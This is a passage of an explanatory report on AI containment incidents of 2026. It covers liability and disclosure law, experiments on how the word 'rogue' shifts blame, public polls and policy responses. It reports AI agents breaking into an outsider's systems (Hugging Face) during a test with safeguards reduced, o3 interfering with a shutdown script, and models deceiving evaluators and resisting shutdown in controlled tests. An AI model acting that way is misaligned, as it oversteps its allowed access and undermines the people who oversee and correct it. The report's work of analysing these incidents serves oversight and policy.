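Legal liability can depend heavily on the original instruction, as an old case shows. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed computers at universities and military sites. He said he had not meant to cause damage. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended the unauthorised access, and the law did not require intent to cause damage. He had written his program to enter other people's machines, whereas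 OpenAI's staff had pointed their agents at a test target.

That difference favours OpenAI. Some of its staff knew before the tests resumed on 7 July that agents had abused Artifactory, but knowing that the abuse might happen again is not the same as intending it.

"No human directed it" could be a strong defence to a charge that requires intent, but it is a poor defence to a negligence claim, where the issue is whether people chose a safe set-up and watched it properly. The phrase may help the plaintiff, who can ask why nobody was supervising a system with orders to attack. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause.

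Victims can bring civil claims under the CFAA, but the Act rules out suits over negligently designed software. A company in Hugging Face's position would probably have to rely on state negligence law, which often limits compensation for purely financial losses. Calling a model "rogue" could therefore help its developer in a criminal case but do little for it in a civil one.

### The chatbot that did not answer for itself

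A Canadian tribunal has rejected a version of the argument that software is responsible for its own conduct. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told Moffatt to buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. According to another page on the website, the airline didn't give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

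Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in February 2024, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that Air Canada had negligently failed to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812 including interest and fees. "Separate legal entity" was Rivers' description of the argument, but many retellings present it as the airline's own claim, much as headlines attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI.

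The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a customer who had relied on a company's website. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer and didn't rely on anything OpenAI's agents wrote. A court would first have to decide that OpenAI owed a duty of care to outsiders whom its test might harm. Rivers' refusal to let the airline treat its own chatbot as a separate party is still relevant, and he reached that result without deciding whether the chatbot understood anything.

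### Late disclosure, candour and silence

Disclosing an incident can reduce or increase trust in a company, often in the same week. After OpenAI identified itself as the source of the July intrusion, Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf thanked it for its transparency, Claims Journal reported. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called the incident "extremely alarming" and demanded mandatory safety tests and disclosure of security incidents. The Philadelphia police objected mainly to Anthropic's delay in the case of the false murder tip. These individual reactions can't show how much trust companies keep on average by admitting incidents promptly.

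A simple model shows when punishing companies for disclosing incidents leads them to stay silent. Let *D* be what a company loses by disclosing an incident, *P* the extra penalty if it hides the incident and others discover it, and *q* the chance that they do. A company that wants only to minimize its expected loss will disclose if *D* < *q*(*D* + *P*), or equivalently if *q* exceeds *D*/(*D* + *P*).

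If *D* and *P* are both $10 million, the company discloses the incident only when discovery is more than 50 percent likely. If lawsuits double *D* to $20 million, the threshold rises to 67 percent. Raising *P* to $40 million as well lowers it to 33 percent. Penalties for disclosed incidents therefore don't have to lead companies to conceal them, provided that the penalties for concealment rise much faster.

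OpenAI could hardly have kept the July intrusion secret, because Hugging Face had already published its account and gone to the police. Anthropic's disclosure nine days later looks more voluntary, because its victims had noticed nothing. But OpenAI's announcement had made it harder for other companies to keep secrets, especially when several of them used the same contractor.

Concealing an incident from regulators can lead to a criminal conviction. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's security chief, hid a 2016 theft of customer data while the FTC was investigating the company's security. A jury convicted him of obstruction in 2022, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025. The case is relevant to employees at OpenAI and Anthropic who are now answering the FTC's demands.

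Outside investigators face a milder version of the same problem. METR explained that its work depends on strong relationships with AI companies, which gives it a further reason to worry about deterring them from inviting investigators. OpenAI commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR stood by its conclusions, and OpenAI had given the investigators more data after they criticised gaps in the first sets. Still, an investigator that relies on companies for future invitations has a reason to soften its criticism, which is an argument for giving some investigators a legal right of access.

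### Reporting duties and protected disclosure

Casar's proposal for mandatory disclosure would reduce the advantage of staying quiet, but only if the duty covers the right events. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure only after death, injury or catastrophe. A better trigger for containment incidents would be unauthorised access to an outsider's system, regardless of the damage. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's four hacking incidents. It would also produce many reports of minor incidents, and a regulator without enough technical staff might miss the serious ones.

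Protected disclosure is meant to make coming forward less risky. American aviation has used it since the 1970s. Pilots and others can report mistakes to a programme run by NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations reported within ten days. Accidents and crimes are not protected. This approach suits near misses better than break-ins, because a near miss leaves no victim with a claim for compensation.

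American evidence law generally bars plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, because allowing this would discourage repairs. The rule would probably cover OpenAI's new monitoring but not its written admission that staff should have responded earlier. Extending the rule to reports filed with a regulator would let engineers explain their mistakes more freely, while victims could still use the underlying logs and alerts to prove what happened.

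SB 53 protects certain safety employees from retaliation when they report serious dangers, and it keeps companies' incident reports out of California's public records. The secrecy may make companies more candid with officials, but it leaves journalists dependent on the companies' own statements, in which companies choose what to emphasise, as OpenAI did in July. A reporting law could require a short public account with the date of discovery, the affected organisations, the safeguards that were off and any earlier warnings. Companies could keep technical details confidential until they had fixed the flaws. Reporting an incident should not give them immunity for the harm, or a company could avoid liability for a careless test by reporting it early.

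## Experiments on how wording changes readers' judgments

Critics argue that "went rogue" misleads readers and shifts blame away from companies. Researchers can test this claim by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a text and comparing their answers. The experiments so far suggest that replacing human-sounding words with neutral ones changes opinions very little, at least straight away. Judgments of blame change much more when the text gives different facts about what the AI system and the people around it did.

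### Matched texts with and without human-sounding words

Hou, Hao, Park and Linzen ran the most direct test in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they collected 900 responses from people in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each participant read seven or eight pages of articles about AI and took a nine-question reading test. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven answers right, leaving 815 people.

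Four of the five reading packets formed two matched pairs, one about large language models and the other about recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films on Netflix. The facts within a pair were the same, but one version used human verbs and made the AI system the actor. For example, that version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

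Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of human workers, the effectiveness of safety testing, and AI's overall effect on society. Some subjects had several measures, for a total of 13 outcomes. Participants ranked the responsibility of the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system in short scenarios, such as one in which a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer wrong information about allergies.

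The researchers measured the effect of wording by subtracting the change among readers of the plain version from the change among readers of the human-sounding one. On loss of control, agreement fell by 0.29 points on a five-point scale among people who read the human-sounding text about language models, and by 0.41 among those who read the plain one. The effect was therefore +0.12. For recommendation systems the falls were 0.75 and 0.69, an effect of −0.06. The average of the two effects is 0.03 points, which is close to nothing. (Agreement probably fell in every group because the second survey used more extreme statements, for example that humans may be unable to turn off advanced AI.)

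### What a Bayes factor adds to a null result

An ordinary significance test cannot show that wording has no effect. A high p-value could mean that the effect is absent, or that the study had too few people to find it. Hou and colleagues therefore also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₀₁ = P(data | no effect) / P(data | some effect)

A Bayes factor (BF₀₁) of 7 means that the data are seven times as likely if wording has no effect as if it has one. By convention, values above 3 are moderate evidence for no effect, values above 10 are strong evidence, and values between 1/3 and 3 are weak evidence either way. If a reader initially thinks an effect and no effect are equally likely, the probability of no effect after seeing the data is BF₀₁ / (1 + BF₀₁). For loss of control, BF₀₁ was 7.14, which makes that probability 88 percent.

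| Outcome | BF₀₁, both technologies | BF₀₁, language models only |
|---|---|---|
| User's responsibility | 6.67 | 2.64 |
| Developer's responsibility | 6.36 | 4.91 |
| AI system's responsibility | 7.32 | 2.82 |
| Loss of human control | 7.14 | 1.94 |
| Replacement of workers, combined | 9.17 | 3.28 |
| Whether AI will match human teachers | 1.78 | 0.63 |
| Five other questions on replacement | 3.82 to 6.19 | 2.05 to 6.72 |
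| Safety testing | 7.96 | 3.08 |
| Effect on society | 8.21 | 6.64 |

With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, though none of it was strong. For language models alone, the systems involved in the containment incidents, it favoured no effect on only seven. The results were inconclusive for loss of control and for the responsibility of the AI system, two of the outcomes that matter most to the argument over "rogue".

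A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers expect if there is one. Hou and colleagues treated an eighth of each scale, or half a point on a five-point scale, as a small but meaningful effect. When they halved that size, the Bayes factor for language models and loss of control fell from 1.94 to 1.09, which is no evidence either way. The study is therefore much better at ruling out large effects than small ones, and a small effect could still matter if millions of people read the same story.

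### An openly alarming packet

The fifth group, of 97 people, read excerpts from three articles about the dangers of AI: a paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of its blackmail tests. Hou and colleagues did not change the wording.

After reading this packet, participants rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale than before, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if the first rating had changed as if it had not, and 37 times as likely for the second. The neutral packets had made people slightly more positive on both questions. A single reading session can change answers to this survey, so an insensitive survey cannot explain why human-sounding words had so little effect.

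However, the evidence favoured no change in how readers of the alarming packet ranked the responsibility of users and developers. The result for loss of control was inconclusive, but the analysis may have missed an effect. Hou and colleagues compared these readers with their own earlier answers and found that agreement fell by 0.14 points. The later statements were more extreme, and agreement fell further in all the neutral groups, which answered the same statements, so the packet may well have increased worry about control.

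Participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading. People who read the alarming packet used more human terms the second time. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor they report is 2.67, below their own threshold for even moderate evidence.

### Trust and labels

Two earlier experiments also found that wording had little effect. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga, Zukerman and Bender (2024) showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products. Overall, people were no more likely to trust products described in human terms, and the type of product seemed to matter more. Inie and Bender advise against describing AI in human terms, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

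In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then asked them to judge three stories about AI that assists drivers. They had predicted that people would blame a "trustworthy" system less. The average blame ratings on a five-point scale were 3.50 for "trustworthy" and 3.52 for "reliable", and a difference larger than about 0.14 points falls outside the margin of error.

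The "trustworthy" label made people more likely to agree that such systems care about our well-being. But Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that their guidelines described trustworthy AI as something that should care about ethical norms, so some participants may have repeated what they had just read.

Many readers may not take human verbs literally. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans to rate 26 things, including machines, animals and companies. On average, participants thought ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. This somewhat supports Henry Shevlin's view that people use mental words about software without meaning them literally. But people can hold a machine responsible without believing that it feels anything. In the same survey, participants gave Tesla's self-driving software about as much moral responsibility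 as a chimpanzee, but less than a corporation.

### Who caused the bank hack?

Experiments that change the story itself produce much larger differences. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with British and American participants, all about an invented case in which an AI system breaks into bank accounts. In the basic version, a user asks the system to "generate money quickly", and it chooses to do so by hacking.

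Participants rated how much each party caused the losses and how much it deserved blame, both from 0 to 100. They rated each party separately, so the scores do not have to add up to 100. The table shows the average causality rating, with the average blame rating in brackets.

| Study and situation | Human user | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI chooses to hack | 42 (45) | 80 (78) | – |
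| 2. User orders the hack | 82 (87) | 62 (47) | – |
| 2. AI chooses to hack | 51 (50) | 80 (74) | – |
| 2. AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 48 (49) | 78 (73) | – |
| 3. AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 84 (87) | 56 (57) | – |
| 3. AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 93 (94) | 27 (26) | – |
| 4. User orders the hack, developer had ignored a warning | 86 (88) | 54 (49) | 78 (78) |
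| 4. AI chooses to hack, developer had tested too little | 38 (36) | 73 (68) | 82 (82) |
| 5. User orders the hack, AI described as two parts | 89 (93) | 52 (48) and 57 (50) | – |
| 5. AI chooses to hack, AI described as two parts | 25 (28) | 69 (70) and 78 (79) | – |

The first study had 50 participants, who rated the AI system well above the user. Twenty-six percent of their explanations for the ratings referred to intention or foresight, and 20 percent referred to autonomy.

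The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI system decided for itself. When the user chose both the goal and the means, participants gave the user 82 for causality and the AI 62.2. When the AI chose the means, they gave the user 50.9 and the AI 79.5. The gap therefore went from 19.8 points against the user to 28.6 points against the AI, a swing of 48.4 points:

- The AI's rating rose by 79.5 − 62.2 = 17.3 points.
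- The user's rating fell by 82 − 50.9 = 31.1 points.

Nearly two-thirds of the swing came from participants holding the user less responsible. But the user's behaviour also changed, from ordering a crime as a "malicious user" in the first version to making a vague request for money in the second. Some of the 31 points must reflect his better behaviour, so the AI's autonomy can't explain the whole swing. The third version supports this reading, because the ratings hardly changed when the AI also chose its own goal, after Brown had merely mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign.

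In the third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. When a human chose to hack the bank after a vague request from an AI, participants rated the human 92.7 for causality, compared with 79.5 for an AI that had made the same choice. Participants therefore did not treat the AI as fully equivalent to a human culprit. In the version where the AI ordered the hack, the story called it "the rogue AI system", but participants still blamed the human more, by 87 to 57. No group read the same story without "rogue", so the study can't isolate the word's effect.

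### When the company enters the story

In the fourth study, which comes closest to the dispute about companies, Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story. In the version where the AI chose to hack the bank, the developer had failed to run proper security tests, and Brown had gone grocery shopping while the system worked.

Participants blamed the developer most, with a score of 82, followed by the AI at 68 and the user at 36. The user's blame score was 50 when the story had no developer. Adding a developer lowered it by about 13 points, even though leaving the system unattended made the user look more careless. The AI's score fell by only about 5 points, which was not statistically significant.

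This result is evidence against the fear that calling a system "autonomous" excuses the company that made it. Participants read that the AI had "decided, autonomously" to commit the crime and still blamed the developer most. They seem to have thought that they could blame both the AI and its developer. The other human received less blame when the developer was present.

However, participants could blame the developer because they had read exactly what it did wrong. Readers of a news report that describes an autonomous attack but omits the disabled safeguards don't have that information. The experiment also had a separate user, Henry Brown, whereas OpenAI was both the developer and the user in the Hugging Face intrusion. Nobody knows whether readers would combine the blame for both roles or treat OpenAI as leniently as participants treated Brown.

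The fall in the user's blame was only just statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.044 against the usual limit of 0.05. Carro and Lagnado found no significant change in the AI's rating, but they did not calculate Bayes factors, so a modest fall is still possible.

The fifth study is the most worrying for anyone who wants readers to notice the people involved. It described the AI system as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Although Brown behaved exactly as before, his causality rating fell from 50.9 to 25.0. Explaining in detail how an AI system works may therefore make the people around it seem less important, at least when they did nothing obviously wrong.

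In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a computer-generated portrait for $432,500, and much of the publicity presented the algorithm as its creator. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described a similar artwork to two groups, presenting the AI to one group as a tool used by an artist and to the other as an artist in its own right. The second group assigned less responsibility to the human artist and more to both the AI and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm.

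### Where the blame goes when nobody can blame the AI

Critics of the word "rogue" sometimes write as if blame taken off the AI would automatically go to the company. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, with 199 Americans acting as jurors in invented cases, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI itself. They divided it again after learning that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault.

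In the first round, 36 percent put some fault on the AI. The second round removed the AI from the list of possible culprits, and part of its fault often went to the user or even the victim instead of the company. This happened in 27 to 73 percent of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted. They had deliberately written scenarios in which the victim could share some fault, for example by failing to check whether a call was genuine, so the rate might be lower for a more blameless victim. Removing the AI as an option is also different from telling people what the company did.

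### Stories about extinction and worries about the present

Some critics think that dramatic stories about AI escaping control distract the public from problems such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the headlines each group saw differed in content but not in style.

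Headlines about AI catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment, ratings of AI's ability to cause such harms rose by 0.18 points. Participants in every group of the third experiment considered present harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

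The second experiment gave some evidence that catastrophic headlines distract readers from present harms. People who saw these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run, and the larger third experiment did not replicate it. The evidence against distraction is therefore good but not uniform.

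Talk of extinction could also distract institutions without changing what individuals worry about. Freire and colleagues point out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews evidence on public and policy debate and judges the distraction claim largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown. This evidence is weaker than an experiment, because attention to present harms might have grown even faster if fewer people had been talking about extinction.

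Containment incidents can involve both present harm and future risk. The Hugging Face intrusion harmed a company, and the AP's story also presented it as a warning about the future. Such a report could plausibly increase concern about both.

### Words, facts and messages

The results look less contradictory when changes to an article's words, facts and message are considered separately. Replacing "the model decided to attack" with "the model launched an attack" changes only the words. Adding that no employee chose the target, or that the company had left its monitoring software off, changes the facts. Building the whole article around a warning that humanity is losing control changes the message. Hou and colleagues tested wording with their matched packets and found almost no effect. Their alarming packet and Hoes and Gilardi's headlines tested messages, and both clearly changed some opinions.

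Carro and Lagnado mainly changed facts, but some wording changed too. When their AI system chose the crime, the story also said that it "took the initiative", so the effect of that phrase can't be separated from the effect of the choice. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their study of art. Wording had only a weak effect in the matched packets, so the facts probably caused most of the effect in both studies.

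That argument has a gap because the studies asked different questions. Hou and colleagues asked readers for general opinions about AI and for judgments of scenarios unrelated to the articles they had just read, while Carro and Lagnado asked who had caused the event in the story. A loaded verb might affect how readers judge one event without changing their view of AI as a whole, and the matched packets could not have detected that.

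"The model thinks" and "the model processes" can describe the same event, but "the model went rogue" adds the claim that the system disobeyed somebody. Readers who believe that claim will think the system acted autonomously, and information about autonomy changed judgments most in the bank studies. Hou and colleagues' null result is therefore a good reason to worry less about "learns" and "understands", but a much weaker reason to worry less about "rogue".

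### The missing test of incident headlines

No published experiment appears to have used real headlines about the 2026 incidents. The matched packets contained calm explanations of technology, and the studies of blame used invented cases. All the participants were paid volunteers from online panels, who may differ from the public in relevant ways. In Hou and colleagues' sample, for example, 89 percent had already used a chatbot, and people who have used one may be harder to influence.

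Most participants read one set of texts and answered immediately. News readers may see "rogue AI" dozens of times over several months, and the effect could grow or fade with repetition. Hou and colleagues also kept only people who had read closely enough to pass a test, whereas many news readers see only the headline.

A better experiment could use one accurate article about the Hugging Face intrusion and vary its headline in two ways. Half the readers would see a headline saying that OpenAI's models "went rogue", and the other half would see one saying that they "hacked" another company. For half of each group, the headline would also say that OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test. Everyone would then say how much they blamed the models and the company, and answer again a few weeks later. This would show whether the loaded phrase "went rogue" affects blame by itself, and whether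 mentioning the reduced safeguards affects it more.

Such a study would need to be large. Hou and colleagues had about 170 readers in each language-model group, which gave them an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take roughly 3,100 people in total, fewer than the 4,800 in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment.

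## Public opinion and policymakers after the incidents

Experiments can isolate one article's effect on its readers, but usually only over a few minutes. Opinion polls reflect months of news, but mix its effects with those of other events. American polls from the autumn of 2026 found a great deal of worry about AI, most of which predated news of the Hugging Face intrusion.

### What the autumn polls asked

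The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. About as many said the same about protecting workers, so the figure may partly reflect a general wish for protection.

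Quinnipiac University published its own poll on 30 September. It asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, for the total of 73 percent in the headline of its press release, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The release opens with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", so the pollster used the newspapers' word "rogue" in its summary, though not in this question.

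The words "could" and "potentially" make the question easy to say yes to, and somebody who puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent might reasonably be somewhat concerned. Other pollsters got very different figures with other wording. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported in mid-September that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome. When YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, 41 percent were. Only 27 percent called extinction because of AI likely in a poll of 3,008 registered voters that Jain (2026) described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. These polls also differ in date and sample, so wording can't explain the whole gap. But most Americans can be concerned about extinction without expecting it.

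Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing it. Fifty-two percent said humans and 33 percent said AI agents. The result would probably have been closer if stories about rogue machines had come to dominate the public's idea of the danger. However, the question didn't include careless testing by an AI company as an option, so the result doesn't show how many people share Kate Klonick's view of the Hugging Face intrusion. Seventy-four percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which suggests that many would be open to her view.

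The September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) was closer to the subject of the incidents. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. That worry combines acting without direction, which the year's incidents showed, with intending to hurt people, of which they gave no evidence. Someone who had read an accurate account of the Hugging Face intrusion might still have been unsure how to answer.

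### Worry that came before July

Several pollsters had asked about the pace of AI earlier in the year. RealClearPolling, a website that collects polls, described a January survey by Fox News in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the Pew Research Center's February survey of 5,119 adults. YouGov (2026) polled on the subject for The Economist in May.

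| Fieldwork in 2026 | Pollster | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Fox News | 59% | 33% | 6% | – |
| 17–23 February | Pew | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| 9–11 May | YouGov | 71% | 27% | 2% | – |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The highest figure comes from May, two months before the first disclosure. The polls differ in design, so this doesn't show that the public became less worried over the summer. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16 percent did. Excluding them raises the share who thought AI was moving too fast from 63 percent to 75 percent (63 / (63 + 19 + 2)). Between February and September, worry therefore rose by one point counting the unsure respondents, or fell by about ten points excluding them.

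The parties also differed more in the later poll. In May, 77 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast. In September, AP-NORC found 76 percent and 54 percent. The change of pollster must account for some of the wider gap, but one would not expect this pattern if frightening stories had alarmed everyone. Many people's answers about AI may now depend partly on their view of the government in charge of it.

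Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after the incidents, which allows a better comparison. In March, 55 percent of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, the share was 53 percent. The 11-point rise came before the incidents, and the share did not rise after them.

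A small rise is still possible. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 people in March. If its September sample was about as large, the margin of error on the change is roughly 3.7 points, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of almost 6 points to a rise of almost 2. A question about daily life may also miss some of the alarm, since people can be alarmed by a break-in at a software company without expecting it to affect them.

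Pew polled on the subject again from 12 to 18 October, surveying 5,273 adults. Park (2026) reports in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* that more people were worried that AI was moving too fast. But negative expectations about AI's effect on the environment and on schools also rose sharply. Those concerns have little to do with agents escaping a sandbox, so something broader than the incidents was probably making people more pessimistic.

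### Five surveys and their dates

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys for Our World in Data. Roser used only surveys that had recruited people at random, not panels that anyone can join, which can give very inaccurate results. In one such panel, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew got 3 percent when it asked its own panel the same question.

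| Pollster | Fieldwork in 2026 | Adults | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55%, more harm than good | 34%, more good than harm |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | Nearly 40%, more harm than good | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | Larger share | Smaller share |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52%, more concerned than excited | 9%, more excited than concerned |
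| Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 17%, "extremely bad" for society | 2%, "extremely good" for society |

The Ipsos row shows only the two strongest answers. More people were negative than positive in all five surveys, so the overall finding is unlikely to be an accident of wording. It is not a finding about the incidents, though, because four of the surveys had finished before OpenAI named its models as the source of the intrusion on 21 July.

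Pollsters often publish weeks or months after they interview people. Pew used its June survey for *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), published on 18 August, and for another article in September. Someone who read either article after a summer of stories about rogue AI could easily have taken it for the public's reaction to those stories. The young adults in the August article were worried about jobs. Gallup (2026) found the same worry in its May survey, in which 79 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs, up from 73 percent a year earlier.

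### What a before-and-after comparison would need

If a pollster had asked the same question in early July and in September and found a clear rise, several things besides news coverage could have caused it. Company leaders were publicly calling for a slowdown, data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections, and more people were using AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, an account of a university survey, reports that 72 percent of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024.

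Opinion was already changing before July, so a flat line is the wrong baseline. Quinnipiac's measure of expected harm rose by about a point a month between April 2025 and March 2026. At that rate, it would have reached 61 percent in September instead of 53. The 8-point gap does not show that the incidents made people expect less harm, because the trend may have levelled off anyway, and two earlier readings are too few to tell.

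A good study would need several waves before July. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has made a useful start. It asked 1,330 adults in February and March, and 1,320 in June and July, what effect AI would have on the country over the next ten years (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). The second wave ended two days before OpenAI's statement, so another wave with the same wording would give a fairly clean measure of opinion after it.

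Researchers would also need to know who had seen the coverage. They could then compare the change among those people with the change among everyone else:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

Suppose the share of people who think AI is moving too fast rises from 60 to 70 percent among those who followed the incidents, and from 58 to 64 percent among those who did not. The estimated effect is 10 − 6 = 4 percentage points. This estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, but people who follow stories about AI break-ins probably also read more about AI and jobs, which could change their views too.

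Those four points would be the effect of learning about the incidents, not of the word "rogue". A sober headline about a company's agents breaking into another company might have worried people just as much. Newspapers ran the same AP story under different headlines, so researchers could isolate the effect of the wording by comparing people who saw "broke free from human control" with people who saw a milder version. This would not be as good as a randomized experiment, because editors choose headlines with their readers in mind, but it would measure real reading over a longer time.

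A pollster would also need nearly 9,000 people in each wave, about four times AP-NORC's sample, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 64 to 66 percent. Interviewing the same people twice would reduce that number considerably.

### How the incidents entered the political argument

Advocates of stricter rules were citing misbehaving models before any of the break-ins became public. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report*, published in June 2026 alongside a survey of voters, presents the arguments for and against stricter regulation. According to the report, supporters argue that leading models "already pursue goals their operators did not set", and that they deceive evaluators and resist shutdown in controlled tests.

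The qualification "in controlled tests" is fair, and many headlines about the 2025 blackmail and shutdown tests left it out. The claim about models inventing their own goals is weaker. In Palisade Research's shutdown test, o3 interfered with the shutdown script while working on maths problems the researchers had given it, so it seems to have been pursuing the goal its operators set while ignoring another instruction. The Hugging Face intrusion, a month later, gave supporters a better example of danger, but not of a model inventing its own goals, because most of the agents were still trying to pass a test.

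Public Citizen made the opposite simplification when it told Congress that OpenAI had set its models' objectives. OpenAI had set the task, but nobody there had chosen Hugging Face as the target.

Texas congressman Greg Casar demanded mandatory safety tests and disclosure after the intrusion. The missed warnings, which OpenAI left out of its first public statement, support both demands. Casar also pressed Anthropic for the prompts and the models' reasoning from its own incidents. He was right to ask for these, since they help distinguish a badly specified test from a model that ignores limits.

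Polls gave candidates a reason to take an interest in AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that in late September, 71 percent of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI. In the same poll, 42 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI and 29 percent the Republicans. In AP-NORC's poll, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent the Republicans and 39 percent neither. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when voters volunteered it, as 13 percent did, so the way it asked the question may explain part of the Democrats' lead.

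Voters can also prefer a candidate's position on AI without basing their vote on it. In Jain's poll, which finished in early June, only 6 percent of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. The incidents may have raised that number, but it would have had to rise a lot for AI to become a major voting issue.

### From the June order to the December deadlines

Most of the year's federal measures came after the incidents, but the first came before them. President Trump issued an executive order on 2 June that modestly increased oversight of the most advanced models while keeping the administration's generally deregulatory approach, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*. The order came seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure and eight weeks after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview. A company's warning about its own model is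 therefore a more plausible influence than any containment incident, though the timing alone doesn't show that the warning influenced the order.

| Date | Step | Connection with the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on oversight of advanced models | Too early to be a response to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| July | Casar demands mandatory tests and disclosure | Responds directly to the intrusion |
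| 29 September | White House accord with AI companies | Ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure |
| 31 December | Deadline for safety teams and outside auditors | Puts the accord into practice |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls due | Puts the accord into practice |

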